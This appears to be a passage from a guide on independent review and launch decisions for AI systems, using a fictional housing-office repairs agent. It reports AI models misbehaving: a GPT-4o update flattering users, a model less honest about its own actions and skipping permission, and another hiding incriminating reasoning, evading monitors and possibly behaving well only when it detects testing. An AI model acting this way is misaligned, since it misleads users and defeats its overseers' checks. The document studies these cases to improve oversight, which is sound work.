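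Raji and colleagues illustrate SMACTR with two invented projects, a smile detector for photo booths and a tool for screening reports of child abuse. They reason that the audit might lead the developers to collect better training data for the first and abandon the second. These examples explain the method well but aren't evidence that it finds more faults than a less formal audit would. The researchers also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and warn that audits can become "acts of reputation management".

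Microsoft divides review among responsible-AI staff in its product groups, a central office, a red team and outside firms. Staff inside a product group know the product but work beside colleagues who are waiting to launch it. The central office is more independent, but it oversees too many products to know each one well. A smaller organisation can divide the work in a similar way without separate departments, by having one reviewer who knows the service and another whose manager has no stake in it.

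### Independence from the deadline

Reviewers who are independent of the builders can still run out of time. Suppose the office plans six weeks for review and the supplier delivers three weeks late. If the launch date is fixed, the reviewers lose half their time. The plan should start the six weeks on the day the reviewers receive the complete papers and a working test copy, so that a late delivery delays the launch.

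Canada suggests allowing one to three months for the review. It should begin once the experts can judge the actual system, but early enough for the department to fix what they find. The experts first check the answers in the scoring questionnaire. If those answers are wrong, the experts should go no further until the department has dealt with the errors. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production. The final report and the department's response go to the responsible assistant deputy minister before launch.

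Outside testers sometimes work much faster. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the independent testing organisation SecureBio, assesses how far an OpenAI model could help somebody misuse biology. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and completed its final report on 13 November, 18 days after getting access. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

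SecureBio still found a weakness in an early variant, which rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening when a separate layer of filters was switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that test. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so the weakness was limited to one layer of protection. SecureBio's quick preliminary report helped because it left OpenAI time to change the model.

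The short timetable suited a narrow question, ready-made tests and a team that had assessed earlier models. A reviewer who has never seen the housing office's booking system would need longer. When a bank urgently needs a model that hasn't been validated, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting its use or watching it more closely until the validators have finished. If a cold snap meant the housing office urgently needed its agent, the office could let it draft replies but not book contractors until the review was finished.

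### Outside auditors and their fees

The housing office's supplier knows the agent better than anyone, but if the office relied on the supplier's own assessment, or on a consultant the supplier recommends, it would be trusting people who gain from the sale. An outside auditor can avoid this, depending on what the auditor is allowed to see and who pays for the audit.

SecureBio could learn about the second layer only because OpenAI provided variants without some of the usual safeguards. Government testers can get similar access. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Such tests show what a model can do if the safeguards fail, but not how the public product behaves, so a reviewer also needs tests of the public product.

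An auditor of the repairs agent should have the agent's full instructions and permissions, the logs of every tool call, the raw results of earlier tests (including tests of failed versions), and a test copy that accepts the auditor's own messages. These would be more useful than the model's weights, which the auditor would not need. The auditor should also be able to switch off the rule that sends messages about smells to a person, to see how the agent handles those messages itself. The office should write this access into the purchase contract, because a supplier has less reason to agree after being paid.

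In financial auditing, the company under audit normally pays the auditor. Lam and colleagues accept this for AI if there are strong safeguards, and list several that others have proposed:

- a ban on selling other services to the same client
- legal liability for false assurance
- standard criteria for every audit
- selection of auditors by government

The housing office could use the first itself. It could also agree to pay the full fee when the report is delivered, whatever the result.

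Auditors can run their own tests or check the evidence that the organisation has produced. Lam and colleagues prefer checking evidence, partly because it is efficient and partly because auditors may lack the distance to judge their own tests. They work for or with BABL AI, a firm that sells audits, so they have both experience and a commercial interest. Their argument about distance is reasonable, but an auditor who only reads the office's evidence may not discover that its test messages were too easy.

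The office can get much of the benefit of both approaches with little work. Suppose its grader passed 3,000 replies, 5% of them wrongly. An auditor who marked 50 of the 3,000, chosen at random, would have a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake. The auditor could then write 50 new messages and run them through the agent.

Lam and colleagues also want auditors to apply public criteria and publish at least some of their results. Confidentiality agreements often keep the findings of algorithm audits private, so most of these audits do little to help the public or the client's critics. For the repairs agent, a two-page summary for tenants would be a reasonable minimum.

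Six large US companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) are about to hire outside auditors. In September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that followed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

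The auditors could arrive a month before they have any standards to apply, and the companies will write those standards. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The accord may still give outsiders more access than they have had, but a buyer should not treat "externally audited" as a safety finding without knowing what the auditor saw, which criteria it applied and what it found.

### What AI can review

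AI is good at reviews in which somebody can check each finding. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a research agency of the US military, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. They also discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports an average cost of about $152 a task. In a review, AI could similarly check the agent's code, look for hazards that no test covers, or look for test reports that name the wrong version. Staff can confirm such findings by opening the relevant file.

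Judging whether a plan is sound is harder because there may be no answer to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for a coin toss.

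With so few pairs, each model's score could be about ten percentage points too high or too low, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Almost all the scores could plausibly have come from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

Research proposals differ from launch reviews, and the human labels are opinions. But a reviewer deciding whether a hazard list is missing something important faces a similar question. Strong performance on coding or mathematics therefore gives the office little reason to let a model make that judgement alone.

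An AI reviewer may also share the agent's weaknesses. Let b(x) be the chance that the agent mishandles message x, and t(x) the chance that the reviewer would miss the mistake. If the two err independently on any given message, the average share of messages with a mistake that gets past both is

E[b × t] = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E means the average over all messages and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the same messages tend to be difficult for both. Multiplying the two average error rates leaves out the covariance and makes the review look safer than it is.

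Suppose 9,000 of the month's 10,000 messages are clear and 1,000 are vague. The agent misranks 1% of the clear messages and 20% of the vague ones, or 290 in all. The reviewer misses 5% of mistakes in clear messages and 50% in vague ones, which averages 9.5% across all messages. Multiplying 290 by 9.5% gives an estimate of about 28 missed mistakes a month. The actual number is about 105, because most of the agent's mistakes are in the vague messages, which the reviewer also finds difficult.

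The office can measure this effect using a set of the agent's real mistakes, found by surveyors, and a set of mistakes that surveyors planted without regard to the agent's habits. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio is the reviewer's miss rate on the real mistakes divided by its miss rate on the planted ones. A ratio of 1 suggests independence. In the example, the ratio is about 3.8.

Ghanem argues that a shared model makes the problem worse, since a model is unlikely to flag the kinds of mistake it tends to make. He cites research in which models favoured their own writing when judging, and other work in which more capable models made more similar errors. He treats the broader claim, that systems built, defended and tested by related models fail together, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly. Buying the reviewer from a different supplier may help, but two suppliers may have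 trained their models on much of the same public text. A fixed rule, such as a check that every promised visit has a booking, can catch the fault it covers even when the model would miss it.

People share blind spots too. In one experiment, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Human reviewers also lose some independence if they read an AI reviewer's verdict before forming an opinion, so they should write down their own findings first, as staff should when listing hazards.

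Meta has gone further than most companies in automating reviews. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks in new products. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire, AI would identify the risks and requirements, and in most cases the team would get an immediate decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using people to review new and complex issues. That October, the company cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had made many manual reviews unnecessary.

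The episode is weak evidence about the quality of reviews. Decisions could be more consistent, as Meta reports, and still be consistently wrong about something. A useful test would be to give human reviewers a random sample of automated approvals without telling them the result, then count the serious risks missed by the automated system and by the reviewers. Automating low-risk cases could free experts for difficult ones, but only if the questionnaire is a reliable way to identify difficult cases and Meta still employs the experts.

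Ghanem would leave three jobs to people, however good AI reviewers become: deciding what the system ought to do, being accountable for the result, and stopping the system when its own checks may have failed. An AI reviewer could identify a rule in the repairs agent that prioritises broken boilers over broken locks, but somebody at the office has to decide whether boilers should come first.

### A minimum team for the housing office

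The housing office can staff most of a review with people it already has. The times below are rough guesses for a first review, assuming the project team has done the testing.

| Reviewer | Where to find them | Main job | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Internal audit or another department | Obtains the papers, protects the timetable and writes the report | 5 days |
| Surveyor | The repairs service, but outside the project | Ranks a sample of requests before seeing the agent's rankings | 5 days |
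| Evaluation specialist | A university or firm with no ties to the supplier | Checks the samples, graders and pass marks, and repeats some tests | 10 days |
| Security tester | The IT department or a contractor | Tries to misuse the agent's tools and permissions | 5 days |
| Lawyer or data protection officer | Existing staff or the office's usual law firm | Checks legal duties, notices to tenants and the supplier's contract | 2 days |
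| Three tenants | The tenants' association and people it rarely reaches | Read replies, try to complain and describe what would go wrong | 1 day each |

This comes to 30 working days, spread over perhaps six weeks. The evaluation specialist is the only person the office must bring in from outside, and it should not give that role to a confident amateur. The office should pay the tenants for their time and include at least one who has limited English. The head of repairs should answer the team's questions but not join it, because he or she will have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

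Several landlords could share a specialist or lend each other surveyors. Canada warns that reciprocal reviews can look biased, since two organisations that review each other may both be lenient. With three landlords, A could review B, B could review C and C could review A. This prevents a direct exchange of favours, but the reviewers may still want to stay on good terms with the landlords they review.

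Before the team meets, each reviewer should write down their objections and how sure they are of them. Baig and colleagues found that discussing judgements and keeping only the strongly held ones raised estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. Some of the original disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, which a short conversation can correct. If reviewers still disagree after the meeting, the chair should record both views, so that a surveyor's worry about vague gas reports isn't dropped because four colleagues found nothing wrong in their own parts of the system.

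The team can use an AI assistant, preferably one built on a different model from the agent's, to compare documents and suggest missing hazards. The report should disclose this use, as Canada asks its peer reviewers to do. If the supplier refuses to provide logs or a test copy, the chair should report the refusal as a finding, along with every question the specialist could not answer because of it.

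## How does the evidence become a decision to launch, limit or refuse?

In April 2025 OpenAI had good test results for an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, but a few testers thought the new version seemed slightly off. The company launched the update and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch in unusual detail.

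OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check. Offline evaluations tested the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and also looked at its personality. Experts talked to it in sessions that staff called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their ratings, preferences and usage.

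The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI had no launch test for it either, although its published principles for its models discouraged it. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' concerns, and launched the model.

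The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Staff changed its instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

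OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so an A/B test based on what users liked could favour the same fault as the training, which helps explain why the test gave no warning.

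### How OpenAI's reviews have changed

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' opinions, and even if the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and, in some cases, to run an early trial with volunteers.

The sycophancy tests were in use by August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy in offline tests, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common in responses to free users and 75% less common in responses to paying users. The article describes the change as a welcome improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery may leave a subtler kind that users don't notice.

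OpenAI has since widened the range of behaviour it checks. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. A year later, even an incremental update had its own public safety report, whereas OpenAI had not announced the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. The later report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers deception, obedience to restrictions and conversations about mental health.

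OpenAI now carries out some reviews before its staff can use a model widely. In 2026, during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that it paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests (checks that a model does what people intend) that could block internal use of the company's next flagship model, followed by a restricted period before more staff got access.

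In September 2026 OpenAI refused to launch GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about what it had done and at asking permission before continuing with tasks. The company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This is good evidence that OpenAI's reviews can stop a major release. But the test results supported the researchers' concerns, so the case does not show what OpenAI would do if researchers had concerns about a model that had passed every test.

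### How much weight a vague concern deserves

Testers who say that something feels off are often wrong, so an organisation that refused every update they doubted would reject many sound ones. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and testers express unease about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would flag 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 285 of the 950 sound ones. A flagged update would therefore have about a 12% chance of being faulty, compared with 5% for updates overall.

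Good test results should reduce that 12% only if a faulty update would probably have scored worse. They should barely change it if the tests don't measure the suspected fault, or if users enjoy the fault. The decision also depends on how much harm a delay would do. If a two-week delay would reveal the fault, a 12% chance justifies waiting whenever a bad launch would do more than about eight times as much harm as the delay.

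El Filali and Bedar describe informal testing as weak in method but often useful as an early warning. The office should therefore treat unease as a reason to look more closely. If a surveyor says the repairs agent's replies "sound wrong", the test lead could ask her to mark the ten worst out of 100. She might notice that the agent keeps reassuring tenants about leaks nobody has inspected. Testers can then count how often it does this in 300 more replies, turning a vague concern into a measurement within a few days.

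When nobody can turn a concern into a test, the deciding official should hear it directly from the person who raised it, because a project manager's summary will probably make it sound milder. If the official launches the system anyway, the file should include the concern and what would prove it right.

### Criteria that can stop a launch

A launch-blocking criterion is a condition, set before testing, that the system must meet to launch. For example, the office might agree before seeing any results that the agent can miss at most 5% of emergencies. If the agent misses 6%, somebody will point out that this is only one percentage point over the limit, but anyone who still wants to launch will have to ask openly for an exception.

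*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) shows why an overall score alone cannot settle whether to launch, limit or refuse a system. Its index rates an agent from 0 to 100 by combining scores for the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and data, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's ability to control it. The index uses a geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, because one low score lowers it more than an ordinary average. Scores of 95, 90, 85 and 20 have an ordinary average of 72.5 and a geometric mean of about 62. An agent could still pass with 62, so certain failures, such as misuse of a tool, cap the total below the pass mark whatever the other scores are.

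The index also treats missing evidence as a reason to block the launch, which is a sensible rule for buyers, whose suppliers may find it easier to withhold a bad result than to explain it. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the index, and tested it on simulated failures, so there is little reason yet to trust the exact scores. An organisation can adopt the blocking rules without the index. For the repairs agent they might look like this:

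| Subject | The launch stops if |
|---|---|
| Reports of gas | Any test message that mentions a gas smell reaches the ordinary queue |
| Other emergencies | The agent misses more than clerks do, overall or among tenants who write short messages |
| False promises | The office cannot rule out a rate above 0.5% |
| Key-safe codes | A tester obtains one by any method |
| Private information | Any part of a tenant's message reaches another person on the tenancy |
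| Evidence | The supplier withholds logs, or changes the version after testing |

In the GPT-4o case, a written principle had no launch test behind it. To check such a list for similar gaps, the housing office could go through its promises to tenants and write next to each one the test or person that would reveal a breach. Any promise with nothing beside it needs attention before testing starts.

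A criterion can also turn out to be badly written. For example, testers may find that the "gas" rule catches messages about a neighbour's barbecue. The office can correct the wording, but somebody outside the project should approve the change. Testers should then use new messages, since everyone has seen the results on the old ones.

### Comparing the agent with today's service

The pass mark for emergencies is based on how clerks perform because the office will handle repairs with or without the agent. If clerks miss 8% of emergencies, refusing an agent that misses 5% would leave tenants in more danger. If the office required perfection, it would refuse every system and keep a worse service.

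The comparison has to cover the same messages, and an average can hide who gains and who loses. Suppose the office tests 300 past emergencies, 60 of which came from tenants who wrote only a few words:

| Emergencies missed | Clerks | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 240 longer messages | 18 | 3 |
| 60 short messages | 6 | 12 |
| All 300 | 24 | 15 |

The agent is better overall but misses twice as many emergencies as clerks do among the short messages. The office can assign the short messages to clerks and the rest to the agent, which lowers the expected total to nine missed emergencies.

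Some harms have no human baseline. A clerk might occasionally give a private detail to the wrong person, but would not do so for every joint tenancy in the same week. An agent can repeat one mistake thousands of times before anybody notices, so a lower error rate doesn't always mean a lower risk. Comparing a model with its predecessor, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, shows whether the new model is worse, but both could be unacceptable.

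### Severity and reversibility

The office should ask separately how bad a mistake would be and whether staff could undo it. A single risk score mixes the two and makes it harder to choose a safeguard.

| Possible mistake | Severity | Can staff undo it? | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks a dripping tap too high | Minor | Yes | Act alone |
| Sends a clumsy reply | Minor | No, though an apology may help | Act alone, while staff read a sample |
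| Books an unqualified contractor for a gas repair next week | Serious | Yes, if somebody checks in time | Propose the booking to a clerk |
| Tells a violent former partner where a tenant is staying | Serious | No | Nothing, because other software blocks the message |

OpenAI could roll back the GPT-4o update in about a day, but it could not undo the decisions of anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement. Reviewers therefore have to judge whether a deployment's effects can be reversed for the people affected, as well as whether engineers can reverse the deployment itself.

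Severe harm can also justify a safeguard that raises more false alarms. While testing an image generator, Microsoft found that the model sometimes drew children without being asked to, for example in a picture of people on a trampoline. The company made its filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. The housing office could let its gas rule send clerks 50 false alarms a month if that prevented one missed leak.

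### Who may accept the remaining risk

Even an agent that passes every criterion will leave some risk, which the head of repairs must accept or refuse in her own name. An independent reviewer should not make this decision, because the reviewer would then have to defend it in later reviews. The head of repairs also needs the power to stop the agent.

Microsoft's rules for deploying other companies' AI require teams to document the residual risk and their reasons for proceeding. Both need to be specific, because a later reader learns almost nothing from "the risk is low." The head of repairs could instead sign this: "I accept up to 11 false promises of a visit a month until 31 August, because clerks made about 40 a month last year and tenants can phone us about a missed visit." If staff find 30 false promises in April, the agent has exceeded the limit she accepted.

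Her authority should have limits. She might be allowed to accept inconvenience and extra cost, but have to refer a risk of serious injury to the chief executive and the board. Nobody at the office can accept a breach of the law on its behalf. The tenants bear most of the risk without signing anything, so the office should publish the statement and tell them how to reach a person.

OpenAI accepted a more contentious risk with GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when told to try. OpenAI released the model anyway, citing better results in alignment tests, and added monitoring whenever outside users' versions used tools. Transformer, a publication about AI, objected that the model could tell when it was being evaluated and so might only be pretending to behave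 well. OpenAI later clarified that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Publishing the weakness let outsiders challenge the decision, but OpenAI both accepted the risk and earned money from the launch.

### Writing the argument down

By this stage the file may contain hundreds of pages, and the head of repairs has to decide whether they justify launching. An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with the evidence for each claim. Engineers call it a safety case when it is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since adopted it, and some AI companies now include it in their safety policies.

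A case consists of claims, which are statements that could be false; evidence, which is test results or records; and arguments, which are the reasons the evidence supports the claims. People often leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example in which evidence alone supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. "The agent is safe, since it passed 3,000 tests" also lacks an argument, because it gives no reason to think that the tests resemble what tenants will send.

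The author then looks for defeaters, which are reasons the case could be wrong. In a short case for the repairs agent, the main claim is that version 3 is acceptable for ranking requests, answering tenants and booking contractors from 1 March to 31 August.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reports of danger reach a person | A fixed rule forwards them, so the model's judgement doesn't matter | Staff checked the code and ran 3,000 messages | A tenant describes the danger in words the rule doesn't cover |
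| 2. False promises are rare | The test messages were a random sample of last year's | The tests found none in 3,000 messages | The supplier changes the model |
| 3. Clerks correct bad rankings | A clerk confirms each ranking before it takes effect | In a one-week trial, clerks caught 18 of 20 planted errors | Clerks stop reading the messages |
| 4. Short messages get fair treatment | The same facts should produce the same rank | Short and long versions matched in 294 of 300 pairs | Real tenants leave out facts as well as words |

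The case fails at the third claim, which covers six months, because the trial covered only the clerks' first week, when they were alert. This also undermines the first claim, because the clerk is the only remaining safeguard if a tenant describes a gas leak in words that the rule misses. Four separate test reports, each of which looks good, would not show that the first claim depends on the third.

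The fourth claim is too broad. Staff made the short messages by condensing long ones and kept all the facts, whereas a real tenant who writes "leak kitchen" has not mentioned the light fitting. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that style alone rarely changes the rank.

Further testing would help with the fourth claim, but perhaps not with the third. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a similar defeater in an example case, where continued use of AI agents might change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. It rates the problem as serious and says that better evidence or arguments cannot solve it. The office can still narrow its main claim to a deployment in which the agent only ranks requests and drafts replies, and a rotating group of clerks reads every short message without seeing the agent's ranking.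 The case would then no longer depend on one person staying alert.

### The risk of advocacy

An assurance case argues for a conclusion, and its author usually wants the system to launch, so they may look for evidence that supports each claim and stop once there is enough to fill the table. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

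Feakins and colleagues reply that the mistake is writing the case at the end. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash during tests. They want work on a case to start when development starts and continue until the system is retired, so that the case influences the design. A buyer can do this only partly, since the supplier has already trained the model. But if the office had drafted its third claim before choosing the agent's permissions, it might never have let the agent book contractors.

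Another reply is to keep a public list of defeaters, which makes omissions easier to spot. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* leaves some of its defeaters open and treats them as places that need more evidence rather than as proof that the case will fail. An author can still list only weak objections, so somebody else should add to the list.

Some AI researchers would go further and have decision-makers read the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, because authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them, and because their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. A smaller version seems worthwhile for a housing office. The independent reviewer could write one page on how the agent is most likely to harm a tenant,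 for the head of repairs to read before the case for launching.

Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety cases into rigid standards, because the method depends on arguments that fit the system and its setting. This objection conflicts only slightly with launch-blocking criteria. A few fixed limits stop people from justifying a launch despite the worst failures, and the safety case covers everything else.

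### Choices between yes and no

The evidence will often support less than a full launch. The office can limit what the agent does, who uses it or how quickly its powers grow:

| Choice | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running alongside staff | The agent processes live requests, but nobody sees or acts on its output | How tenants and clerks react to it |
| Human approval | The agent proposes an action and a person allows or rejects it | Mistakes that a hurried person doesn't notice |
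| Limited permissions | The agent can draft and rank, but cannot send or book | Problems with the powers it doesn't yet have |
| Phased release | A few tenants use it first, then more | Rare faults, and groups outside the first phase |

Running the agent alongside staff is a good first step because it puts nobody at risk and tests the agent on this week's messages instead of last year's. Clerks must not see the agent's rankings during this stage, or their decisions will no longer be a fair comparison.

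The office should size each later phase by the number of requests it will produce. If the office has 20,000 tenants, a six-week trial with 200 of them would generate only about 140 requests. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 would have a 13% chance of appearing. The trial might still reveal confusing replies or annoyed clerks, but six weeks without a serious fault would be little evidence that rare dangers are absent. The office should also decide in advance what results would lead it to widen, pause or end the trial. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was a small first phase that failed because nobody measured the right thing.

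Microsoft combined three of these choices for Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send email, arrange meetings and do other work in a user's Microsoft 365 account. Microsoft's reviewers and red team identified the main risks, including prompt injection. Cowork can use only the permissions its user already has, and it must ask before sending or changing anything unless the user approved the action in the original instructions. Microsoft offered it through an early-access programme in late March 2026 and released it generally in June. The company says its tests showed greater resistance to the main risks. Its case study includes no failure rates or conditions for moving to general release, so buyers can copy the steps but can't tell how strict they were.

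In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). These organisations, which included Microsoft, could use the model to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

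Restricting who could use Mythos Preview made sense because the main danger was that somebody would misuse a model that worked well. The same restriction would help less with the repairs agent, which could harm an honest tenant by misreading a message. Limiting the agent's permissions matters more for that kind of risk than limiting who may use it.

### When human approval stops being a check

Approval by a clerk is an easy safeguard to promise but a hard one to maintain. The office receives about 480 requests per working day, so a single clerk working seven hours would have 53 seconds to read each message, consider its ranking and correct it. If a proper check takes three minutes, the office needs between three and four clerks. If it assigns only one, it is accepting, perhaps without realising it, that most approvals will be given without a proper check.

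A person who approves an action needs enough time, the original message and the authority to refuse without penalty. The approval rate alone cannot show whether these conditions hold. If clerks accept 99% of rankings, the agent may be excellent or the clerks may have stopped reading. Planting errors can help show which is true. If clerks catch 18 of 20 planted errors in the first month and 6 of 20 in the third, approval is no longer a safeguard, and the official who accepted the remaining risk needs to reconsider that decision.

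Approval can also come too early. Cowork's exception for permission given in the original instructions spares users from confirming every message in a task they have just described. But a user who writes "move my meetings and let everyone know" has approved messages that haven't been written yet, and one of them could reveal a private medical appointment, as in Doshi and colleagues' calendar example.

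Long tasks create another problem, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI found this with its long-running model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. In tests that replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

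The repairs agent could cause the same trouble with much simpler actions. Suppose a contractor cancels, the agent proposes a new date a week later, and a clerk approves it. If this happens six times, a tenant goes six weeks without a working shower, even though each approval was sensible. The clerk should therefore see the repair's history as well as the next booking, and a fixed rule should send any repair with a second cancellation to a supervisor.

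If the office can't afford enough clerks to check actions properly before approving them, it should stop the agent from taking actions that need approval. The agent could still sort messages and draft replies to routine questions. If those tasks save too little time to justify the cost, the office should refuse the launch, even though the agent passed most of its tests.

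## Do such reviews prevent harm?

Reviews sometimes change AI systems before launch, but there is little evidence of how much harm they prevent. Many organisations, including Microsoft, can say how many reviews they have done. A change made because of a review is better evidence, as when OpenAI updated a model after SecureBio's tests. A comparison showing that reviewed systems cause fewer incidents than similar unreviewed ones would be stronger still, but none of the studies below made that comparison.

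### What counts of reviews can show

Epic's sepsis model showed why hospitals should test predictive models locally, but many do not. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The figures come from a 2023 survey in which hospitals described their own practice. They don't measure how thoroughly hospitals tested their models or what they did about bad results.

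Under M-25-21, a US agency can likewise document all seven minimum practices, or properly record a waiver, without showing that its AI harms fewer people.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to publish an independent audit every year and tell applicants about the tool. The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. US officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city also leaves auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

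For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs are out of scope. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software could therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

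Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results have a reason not to publish them. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They also showed that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 once missing demographic data is taken into account. In the example above, suppose 20 more applicants left the question about sex blank and the tool rejected them all. If all 20 were women, the tool would have advanced 40 of 120 women, and their ratio would fall to 0.67.

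In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the city's agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has since committed to adopting most of the auditors' recommendations.

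The state audit is more informative than a count of published reports, because a second team's findings give some idea of how much the first team missed. But it cannot show whether employers now discriminate less. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or just made it harder to monitor.

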